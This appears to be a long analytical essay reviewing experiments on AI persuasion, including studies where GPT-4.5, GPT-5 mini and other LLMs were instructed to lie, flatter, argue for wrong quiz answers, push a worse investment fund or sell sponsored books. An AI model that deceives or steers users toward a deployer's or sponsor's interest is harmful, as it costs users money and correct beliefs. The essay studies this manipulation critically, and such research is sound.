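Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the water (it goes down). Participants got about half of the questions wrong. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser they could message for up to five minutes, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first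 three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched to its answer. In some versions participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they never did.

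| Experiment and adviser | Participant's view of the last question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Sure, and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | Sure, and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
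| 4: LLM | Sure, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Sure, right half the time | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used questions that participants were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched answers on such questions by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used the question each participant was most sure of and had answered correctly. Only about 3% would have switched by chance there, so it was a more demanding test.

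Participants who received feedback learned which adviser to believe. In the third experiment, 67% accepted the helpful adviser's answer and 21% accepted the unhelpful adviser's, which was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of participants, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it is not evidence that participants had worked out which adviser to believe.

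Both 67% and 21% are rates of overreliance, because the adviser in that experiment argued for a wrong answer in every final conversation. Two thirds of the participants whose adviser had a perfect record gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. They had calibrated their reliance to the adviser's record, as they should, and this misled them. A dishonest deployer would want customers to learn to trust its adviser in the same way.

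Feedback also did little to protect participants when they were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, people who had just seen the adviser fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice. People seldom ask a chatbot about things they are sure of, so being unsure may be the more typical case.

During the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted the LLM's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false, so they often noticed that something was wrong with an argument. But they didn't trust the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude from the disagreement that the adviser was unreliable.

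In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons, which helps separate the effect of the LLM's record from that of the conversation. Hints persuaded 17% overall and conversations 42%. With feedback, a good record also made hints more persuasive, raising acceptance from 6% to 25%. On their main measure, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much the record mattered. Participants may therefore have learned to rely on the LLM as they would on a barometer, without forming a relationship with it. The arguments in the conversations then persuaded them further. However, a secondary measure, based on changes in confidence, suggested that the record mattered somewhat more in conversation.

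### People against machines

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 American adults recruited online. All the decision-makers received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before any adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the decision-makers and the humans persuaded 50%.

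Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and falls when people see mistakes. A perfect record did not significantly raise the LLM's initial success at persuading people, while a mixed record left it at 55%. They note that this comparison was not quite fair, since the LLM argued for true answers more often at the start than at the end. A fairer comparison suggested that a good record raised the LLM's success from 74% to 90%, but it had no measurable effect on the humans' success.

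The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and Jones and colleagues often had them defend answers that were not their own. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. Some had the right answer to defend but supported it with nonsense, such as the claim that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Decision-makers learned from feedback that such an adviser had been right, but the explanation gave them little reason to trust that adviser next time. A trained broker selling a familiar product would be a much stronger competitor to the LLM.

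Jones and colleagues did not tell the decision-makers whether they were talking to a person or an LLM. They called both "an advisor" and asked participants at the end which they thought it had been. Of those who had talked to the LLM, 94% recognised it as an AI. Those who had talked to a person could not tell, and 53% of them thought it was an AI. Because everyone in this second group had a human adviser, their responses provide a rough test of whether people defer more readily to an adviser they believe is a machine. Those who thought their adviser was human accepted its answer 51% of the time, and those who thought it was an AI did so 47% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

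On this evidence, the LLM's advantage came from what it wrote, not from participants' belief that a machine had written it. This exploratory test rests on 123 final conversations, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and participants guessed whether their adviser was a machine after it had already persuaded them or failed to. Only nine people mistook the LLM for a human, too few for the opposite check. Still, the figures of 83% and 65% are not enough by themselves to support the claim that people lower their guard because an adviser is a machine.

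### Mistake or instruction

The most telling result about manipulation comes from the questionnaire after the first experiment. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Those who had met the unhelpful adviser rated the first explanation 5.7 out of 7 and the second 5.9. By then they knew it had repeatedly been wrong, but could not tell whether the cause was incompetence or intent. In fact the model was following instructions, and could have answered correctly without them.

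A bank's chatbot may give bad advice because it makes mistakes or because the bank has told it to favour a five-year plan. A customer who suspects a mistake will check the arithmetic or ask the chatbot to try again, while one who suspects the bank's instructions will look at other banks. If a customer takes slanted advice for a mistake and asks the chatbot to check its work, it may correct the arithmetic and still recommend the same plan.

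Jones and colleagues also found that an LLM was more likely to persuade participants if it flattered them in its first message. At the sunglasses kiosk, by contrast, compliments made customers distrust the clerk. The quiz adviser had nothing to sell, which may be why its compliments didn't arouse suspicion. But the researchers didn't control when the LLM used flattery, so the link may not be causal. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were better at resisting persuasion, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

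The experiments have limits. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, most were students at one American university, and each had only five short conversations in a single session. People might be more careful with their savings than with a question about a canoe. An adviser that is always wrong is also an unlikely product, because customers would have no reason to keep using it. However, the instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, which many chatbots don't do when they give advice.

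### When a good record hides a bad motive

A more plausible manipulator would be right most of the time. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions for a user, and a sponsor has paid for particular answers to 10 of them. The assistant is right on only 20% of the sponsored questions and 95% of the rest. The user, working alone, would be right on 70% of both kinds. We can use these invented numbers to compare three policies.

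| Policy | Right on 90 neutral questions | Right on 10 sponsored questions | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the assistant | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Always follow it | 85.5 | 2 | 87.5 |
| Follow it only on neutral questions | 85.5 | 7 | 92.5 |

A user who trusts the assistant is not being foolish, because always following it is much better than ignoring it. They may even know exactly how reliable it is overall. But their trust lacks functional specificity, so they miss five answers they would otherwise get right, all on questions where someone has paid for the wrong answer.

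More experience with the assistant helps less than one might expect, because its overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether it is honest or sponsored. If the questions arrive in random order, a user has a 59% chance (0.875⁴) of seeing it answer the first four correctly. In the third experiment, that same record led two thirds of the participants to give up a correct answer. A user who keeps count for longer will learn that the assistant is wrong about one time in eight, but an honest assistant that was right 87.5% of the time on every kind of question would have the same overall record. A user does best by always following the honest assistant but ignoring some of the sponsored one's answers.

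The pattern of errors could reveal the sponsored assistant's bias. Of its 12.5 expected errors, 8 fall among the 10 sponsored questions, which would be hard to miss if the user knew which questions were sponsored. That requires knowing about the assistant's purpose as well as its performance. The user also needs to find out which answers were wrong, which may take five years for a five-year savings plan. Even then, the plan will probably have paid what it promised, and the user may never learn that a better one was available. Experiments with sponsored recommendations show how well people sort the answers when they are told about the payment.

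The same arithmetic shows how much a deployer can sell before users would be better off without the assistant. If the sponsored share of questions is *s*, a user who always follows the assistant is right with probability

0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.20 × *s* = 0.95 − 0.75*s*.

The accuracy a user gets by following all the advice stays above their own 70% until *s*, the share of slanted answers, reaches one third. If the assistant improves to 99% on neutral questions, the limit rises to about 37%. Greater competence thus lets the deployer slant more answers while the user still does better, on average, by following all the advice than by relying on their own judgment.

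Counting answers also treats every question as equally important, which makes the assistant look better than it is. Sponsors are more likely to pay for answers about savings and insurance than about the opening hours of the local branch. If each sponsored question matters ten times as much as a neutral one, a user who always follows the assistant scores 105.5 out of a possible 190, while a user who ignores it scores 133. An assistant with an excellent record can therefore leave its users worse off than if they had ignored it.

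A user who can't tell which questions are sponsored might start to distrust every answer that involves money, and so reject a lot of good advice. If the user would be right about insurance less than 20% of the time alone, even the slanted answers are an improvement. Resisting the advice helps only when the user can identify the slanted answers and has a better source, such as their own judgement or an adviser with nothing to sell.

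The argument's third premise holds that people's lower suspicion of machines is unwarranted. Whether that is true depends on why they are less suspicious. If the bank's customers relax because they think the chatbot calculates well, they may be right, whatever the bank's motives. If they relax because they assume it has no stake in what they choose, its accuracy doesn't justify that assumption, since the sponsored assistant is accurate too. For the same reason, examples of chatbots making things up don't support the premise unless the errors favour whoever is paying.

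## Whether being a machine makes a message more persuasive

Researchers can test the argument's fourth premise, that lower suspicion makes people easier to influence, only if they separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what they say. The best-known contests between AI and human persuaders don't separate the two.

### When an AI wins the argument

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of comparisons that were not ties. Without them, its lead over humans could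 have been due to chance. The article originally reported that the details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced this result to a calculation error, and the corrected difference is not statistically significant.

Participants didn't learn who their opponent was until the end. About three quarters of those who had debated GPT-4 guessed correctly that it was an AI, while those who had debated a person did no better than chance. People who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement. This could mean that people lower their guard with machines. But Salvi and colleagues point out that participants may have taken an opponent for an AI because its arguments were well written, or may have found it easier to concede a debate when they weren't losing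 to a human. When they adjusted for what participants believed, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal details fell only from 81% higher odds to 70%. So most of the advantage had some other source, perhaps the style of argument. GPT-4 argued more analytically, while humans told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz that paid bonuses for accuracy. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could also earn a bonus. These persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

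| Persuader | Correct answers when steered towards the truth | Correct answers when steered away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it was truthful and did more harm when it was not.

The quiz takers had some reason to be on guard, because the instructions warned them that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. Of those paired with Claude, 91% recognised it as an AI. Claude's messages were more than twice as long as the humans' and, in Liu and colleagues' view, expressed more conviction. Its lead over them in persuading people was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline could reflect growing suspicion or weariness with the same confident style.

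A study that finds humans and AI equally persuasive is as hard to interpret as one that finds a difference. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) told 200 Hebrew speakers in advance whether they would be talking to a person or a bot. In live chats about policy, participants changed 23.6% of their answers after talking to a person and 19.2% after talking to a bot, but the difference was not significant. The bot may have argued better than the humans but lost that advantage because participants knew it was a bot, or neither its arguments nor its identity may have mattered.

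### Separating the speaker from the words

Researchers can separate the two by showing everyone the same text and changing only the name on it. They can also cross the true author with the stated one, so that some human writing carries an AI label and some AI writing carries a human label. Suppose readers rate financial advice out of ten. AI-written advice earns one point more because it is clearer, and an AI label costs half a point. With these invented numbers, the ratings would be:

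| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Written by an AI | 6.0 | 5.5 |

When both texts are labeled honestly, the AI's scores 5.5 and the human's 5.0, even though readers mark the AI's text down for being by an AI. Comparing scores across a row shows the effect of the label, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of the writing. An experiment that uses a single text fills in only one row, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that such designs cannot estimate the effect of the true source. But one row is enough to test whether people are more easily persuaded because they think the message comes from a machine.

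Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested all four cells using health information. They asked 142 people online to rate their trust in answers written by either a health professional or an LLM. Each answer was labelled as human or AI, and participants didn't know that some labels were false. They trusted the LLM's answers more than the professionals', but they also trusted answers labelled as human more than those labelled as AI, whoever had written them. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both results. As in the invented table, an AI can earn more trust than a human even though the AI label lowers trust. However, Sun and colleagues measured trust in the information, not whether anyone acted on it, and people have less reason to suspect a health professional than a salesperson.

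### The same arguments under different names

A reader may give a source a low trust rating and still adopt its opinion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion directly. The researchers had GPT-4o write one message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed each of 1,601 Americans one of the messages. A third of the participants read that an expert AI model had written it, a third that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

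The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human expert label, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The AI label could therefore make messages moderately less persuasive than the human expert label, but any advantage is probably small. Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference (0.11 points), though the interval includes an advantage of up to 1.96 points.

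A short message about college athletes is a weak test of people's guard, because few readers have strong views on the subject. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, chose beliefs that people were more attached to. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. Some were told they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. Having GPT-4o write in a more human style also made no significant difference.

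In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to make a chatbot more persuasive, partly because of the machine heuristic. People with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI, and others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew and about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

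That contradicts the idea that people see machines as having no agenda, at least on this topic and among these people. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally, and that the public has become more wary of chatbots. But part of the gap may come from their method. They excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, and had no reason to exclude similarly sceptical people from the AI group. If people who see through a deception are also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective than it was. Boissin and colleagues kept such participants in their main analysis, and found no difference with or without them.

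If the speaker's identity matters little in most of these conversations, their content presumably matters more. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the AI wrote half as much or when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI in this study was trying to correct false beliefs, so it had plenty of good evidence to use, whereas a chatbot selling a poor savings plan would have less.

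### When the argument is bad

A manipulator often has to get a weak argument past the listener. In Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), *Label Over Logic?*, 505 Americans rated how logical they found 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Everyone saw comments from the same pool, but each participant saw only one of five labels. The average ratings of the fallacious comments, out of five, were:

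| Label | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Participants rated sound comments similarly under every label. So they were worse at noticing a human author's mistakes, rather than simply preferring human authors. Those who saw the two labels that put a human first also trusted the commenter more and finished in 25 minutes on average instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that they were checking less carefully.

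In this experiment, people lowered their guard for humans. The AI label didn't make them much more careful than no label, so the gap seems to come from the human label. That gap is surprisingly large for a few words above a comment, and other researchers should try to reproduce it before anyone relies on it. Participants had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies, which most people don't do before reading the news, and the commenters had nothing to sell.

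This result may still help explain why labels made so little difference to the policy messages. Gallegos and colleagues asked for messages based on evidence and expert support, and they suggest that readers find this style credible whoever the author is. A label may matter more when the reasoning is poor. If so, a bank with a bad plan would do better to put a broker's name on its chatbot's messages, which a bank with a good plan would not need to do. The manipulator would then gain an advantage by hiding that a machine wrote the messages, which is a different problem from the one Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander described.

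### Advice about money

In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments with 1,176 people, whose pay depended on their decisions. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser for free, most chose the professional.

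Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations. If so, the name "ChatGPT" put participants off beforehand, and the recommendations themselves won them over. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) also reports that investors distrusted forecasts attributed to an AI model, and perhaps distrusted them even more when the researchers attributed them to ChatGPT.

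Preferring a human adviser protects people from a chatbot's bad advice only while they can choose one. If a bank closes its branches and sends every question to a chatbot, its customers lose that protection and may follow the chatbot's advice more readily than they would have predicted.

### What an average of zero can hide

A label that makes no difference on average may still have effects that cancel out. Suppose that customers who learn their adviser is a chatbot become less suspicious of a hidden commission, which adds two points to their willingness to buy, but also doubt that it understands their circumstances, which subtracts two points. An experiment would show no effect, but a company that later convinced customers of its chatbot's competence would gain the two points. To detect this, researchers have to measure suspicion and perceived competence separately. Gallegos and colleagues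 asked whether the messages seemed accurate, but not whether the author seemed to have a motive. Ballot and colleagues did ask about neutrality, and participants rated the AI as less neutral, so a hidden benefit of this kind is unlikely in their experiment.

The effects of an AI label can also differ between people and cancel out on average. Among the participants who knew they were talking to an AI, Ballot and colleagues found that those who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic thought it more neutral and changed their minds more. But the researchers asked about these beliefs after the conversation, and being persuaded by a machine may raise or lower someone's opinion of machines. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring trust in AI before the conversation. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about two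 more points of belief change, though people with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points. In the policy experiment, older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. A deployer who can choose its audience may therefore gain from an AI label even if the average customer is indifferent to it.

A label can also affect persuasion only if it changes who people think wrote the message. Of the participants who saw an unlabelled policy message, 31% already thought an AI had written it, compared with about 95% of those who saw the AI label. So the label changed that belief for at most about two thirds of readers. If believing that a message came from an AI made it three points less persuasive, comparing the two groups would show a difference of only about two points.

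The problem is worse when people are visibly chatting with a bot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points from labelling a live chatbot as AI, but users had probably already realised it was one. Similarly, when Boissin and colleagues told people they were talking to an expert, only 45% clearly described that expert as human. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

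The effect of attributing a message to an AI also depends on the setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. A customer who only deals with a bank's chatbot may not think about it being a machine, but one who has just spoken to a human broker probably will.

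The most serious limitation for the original claim is the choice of humans to compare with the AI. Participants compared it with a policy expert, an unnamed expert, a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker, none of whom earns a commission. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that their result may reflect how neutral these people seemed as much as any distrust of AI. Like the early studies that Tseng and Fogg reviewed, these comparisons don't show how a machine would compare with a seller.

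### Changing the suspicion instead of the speaker

Researchers can also test the fourth premise without a human speaker, by keeping the machine the same and making some people more suspicious of it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial, and ChatGPT tried to correct it over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

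Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who had read that warning wrote more and argued back more. The result supports the fourth premise better than any of the label experiments, because everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT and only their view of its leanings differed. But ChatGPT still had nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect after the warning. Since ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful, suspicion also left more people with a mistaken belief, another case of Tseng and Fogg's incredulity error.

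A warning about political bias may not work like a warning about sales. Party loyalty makes people angry in a way that a bank's profits rarely do, and a picture of a disliked politician could make people argumentative. Costello and colleagues gave a milder warning, telling some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief then fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so it could have missed an effect as large as the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, which would have been about three points here.

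Suspicion does seem to protect people somewhat, then, but learning that a speaker is a machine doesn't reliably make them less suspicious.

### The comparison the claim needs

An experimenter could test the original claim by giving every customer the same recommendation, from either a broker on commission or the bank's chatbot, and letting them invest real money. The recommended plan would be the best available for some customers, while others could find a better one with a few minutes of checking. If customers checked the chatbot's advice less and bought the poor plan from it more often, the claim would be right. If they bought the good plan from it more often too, they would also have gained something from being less suspicious.

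Several experiments have parts of this design. *AI vs. Human Streamers* comes closest because the human and the avatar used the same sales script. But viewers only said what they would buy, and the product was an ordinary cup, with nothing suspicious for them to notice.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one worse than the other in every respect. A chatbot steered them towards whichever fund it promoted more effectively than human advisers with a financial incentive did. But the chatbot and the advisers used their own words, so the chatbot's advantage may have come from better arguments. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) varies the labels on financial advice independently of who wrote it, but its three sources are an AI, an expert and an online community. None of these experiments presents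 the same words as coming from a commissioned seller and from a machine, and then checks whether people lose money by trusting the machine.

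## Advisers with a hidden or disclosed interest

A manipulator can benefit when people follow the advice of a machine that is serving someone else, even if they trust machines no more than human sellers. In several recent experiments, a chatbot had a goal that could conflict with the user's interests, and in two of them some users were told about it. These experiments measure how much influence a deployer can gain, but it is harder to tell from them how much of that influence comes from lowered suspicion.

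### Two funds and one right answer

Researchers who study financial advice often can't say which choice was right, because the best fund depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by using two funds, one of which pays more whatever the market does.

Participants set up a savings plan with six payments. For each payment they had 100 units of play money, and 400 units were worth £1 at the end. They first decided how many units to put into an index fund each time, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. They then saw the fees of two providers, whose funds tracked the same imaginary share index.

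| Provider | Commission on each purchase | Management fee at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | 9% |
| B | 6 units | 3% |

Someone who invests *x* units each time ends up with

(*x* − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index.

The index grows equally for both providers, so its growth doesn't affect which one pays more. Provider A is better when 0.91(*x* − 2) > 0.97(*x* − 6), which holds for *x* below about 66.7. For someone who invests 40 units, A leaves 34.6 units to grow and B leaves 33.0. For someone who invests all 100, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. The right answer is hard to see at a glance because each provider is cheaper in one respect.

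The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and had instructions to promote one of the providers, chosen at random. It had both providers' fees and the amount the participant was investing. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model neutrally which provider was better, it chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials. Its bad advice in the experiment therefore came from its instructions rather than a mistake, as with the quiz adviser that argued for wrong answers.

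The researchers compared five groups of investors:

- 300 received no advice.
- 600 talked to the chatbot, presented simply as an AI adviser.
- 600 talked to the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which provider earned it.
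- 600 talked to another participant, who earned the same £2.50 as a commission. Investors knew as much about this commission as the previous group knew about the bank's bonus.
- 200 talked to someone who reported working as a financial adviser, on the same terms.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
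|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

### Knowing about the bank's interest

The first two rows of the table help test the premise that lower suspicion makes people easier to influence. Both groups talked to the same chatbot and differed only in whether they knew that a bank stood to gain. Greubel and colleagues expected this knowledge to make investors sceptical and weaken the chatbot's influence, but the two groups chose almost identically. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, knowing about the bank's interest improved investors' choices by 0.8 points. Given the margin of error, the true improvement could be up to about nine points, which would still be small compared with the 29 points by which the chatbot had worsened their choices.

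One possible explanation is that the disclosure did not make investors more suspicious. The researchers asked them how satisfied they were and how much the advice had influenced them, but not whether they suspected the bank. Another is that investors were suspicious but couldn't use that suspicion to choose a better fund. Someone who suspects the bank of favouring Provider A still doesn't know whether A is worse, and in this experiment the promoted fund was the better one about half the time. To find out, investors had to compare the fees themselves, because the experiment gave them nobody else to ask.

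The investors also had little reason to work out which fund was better. Under the experiment's rules, an investor who put all 100 units into the worse fund lost less than 6p on average, out of a payout of about £2.50. The human advisers' commission was more than forty times that loss. A customer investing £50,000 would lose about £1,100 from the same difference in fees, and might well do the calculation. But the investors could not easily tell how small their loss was without working out which fund was better.

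Skill at the task only partly protected investors from bad advice. Those who invested 67 units or more, for whom Provider B was better, tended to be more financially literate. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, perhaps because many people follow the rule of thumb of picking the lowest management fee. That fell to 47.9% when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, and to 70.5% when lay advisers did. Bad advice could reduce this group's accuracy the most because it was so high without advice.

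### Better arguments or less suspicion?

The bank's chatbot influenced investors more than the lay advisers did, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one. With both kinds of adviser, investors knew that someone would profit from their decision. The label experiments had no commissioned human seller for comparison. The difference may mean that people are less guarded with a bank's machine than with a person on commission.

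But the chatbot and the human advisers wrote their own messages, so the chatbot may just have argued better. Many lay advisers probably didn't understand the fees well enough to argue for either fund, since more than a third of people chose the wrong fund on their own.

The professional advisers did better than the lay ones, especially with the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues compared them with the two chatbot groups combined, in which 88.6% of investors chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 34.8% when it promoted the worse. The chatbot's lead was 6.4 points in the first case, significant only at a loose 10% threshold, and 3.6 points in the second, which could easily be due to chance. With about 100 investors on each side, the experiment is too small to show whether a chatbot outsells a professional. The professionals were also typing to a stranger about an unfamiliar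 product for a few minutes, without the office, manner or long acquaintance a broker can usually rely on.

Greubel and colleagues analysed the transcripts to find out why the chatbot was more persuasive. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to the human advisers, most often just one. The chatbot mentioned fees in 90.8% of its conversations, and the human advisers in 80.5% of theirs. The chatbot's messages were also longer and more analytical. But neither the type of argument nor standard measures of language could explain why it was more persuasive.

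The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each adviser's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it who was human. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Each extra rating point was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund, so the 1.49-point gap corresponds to nearly 10 percentage points of influence. The chatbot's overall lead over the human advisers was 12.2 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for the ratings, it fell to 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

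That would leave little for lower suspicion to explain. But when the researchers also accounted for the language measures, a significant lead of 6.3 points remained. Human advisers wrote in a more positive tone, which was associated with greater success and had apparently hidden part of the chatbot's advantage. Roughly half of the lead could therefore come from beliefs about machines, or from anything else the ratings and language measures missed.

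The ratings are also weak evidence about causes. GPT-5 mini was rating messages it had written itself, although Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results. A model may also rate a style as persuasive because people tend to trust that style, in which case the rating already includes some of the trust the researchers wanted to separate from it. Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that the adviser, its label and its words varied together, and that the AI label may have made investors more receptive.

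### When the interests agree

The chatbot helped investors about as strongly as it harmed them. Those who invested 66 units or less benefited most, because choosing the fund with the lower management fee led them to the wrong one. Only 28.1% of them chose the right fund without advice, compared with 85.6% when the bank's chatbot promoted it. Most of these investors would have lost money if they had dismissed the advice because of the bank's interest in it.

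Whether customers should want such an adviser depends on how often the bank's interests agree with theirs. Suppose the fund that the bank promotes is the better one for a share *q* of its customers. If the experiment's results carried over, the share of customers who chose correctly would be

35.2% + 54.8% × *q* with the bank's chatbot, and

48.8% + 31.3% × *q* with a lay adviser on commission.

Customers choosing alone are right 63.7% of the time. Customers with the chatbot do better than this when the bank's fund suits more than 52% of customers, and those with the lay adviser do better when it suits more than 48%. If the fund suits 80% of customers, 79% choose correctly with the chatbot and 74% with the lay adviser. If it suits only 20%, 46% choose correctly with the chatbot and 55% with the lay adviser. A more persuasive adviser is better for customers when the bank's interests mostly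 match theirs, and worse when they don't.

Customers may struggle to tell whether their bank's chatbot is promoting the worse fund. Investors rated their satisfaction with the chatbot at 3.98 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.76 when it promoted the worse one. A regulator might notice that difference when averaging over hundreds of customers, but an individual customer would learn almost nothing from it.

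### A chatbot that sells books

Shoppers usually have more than two options, and often there is no single right answer. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built an online bookshop with about 5,500 Kindle titles. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

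| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
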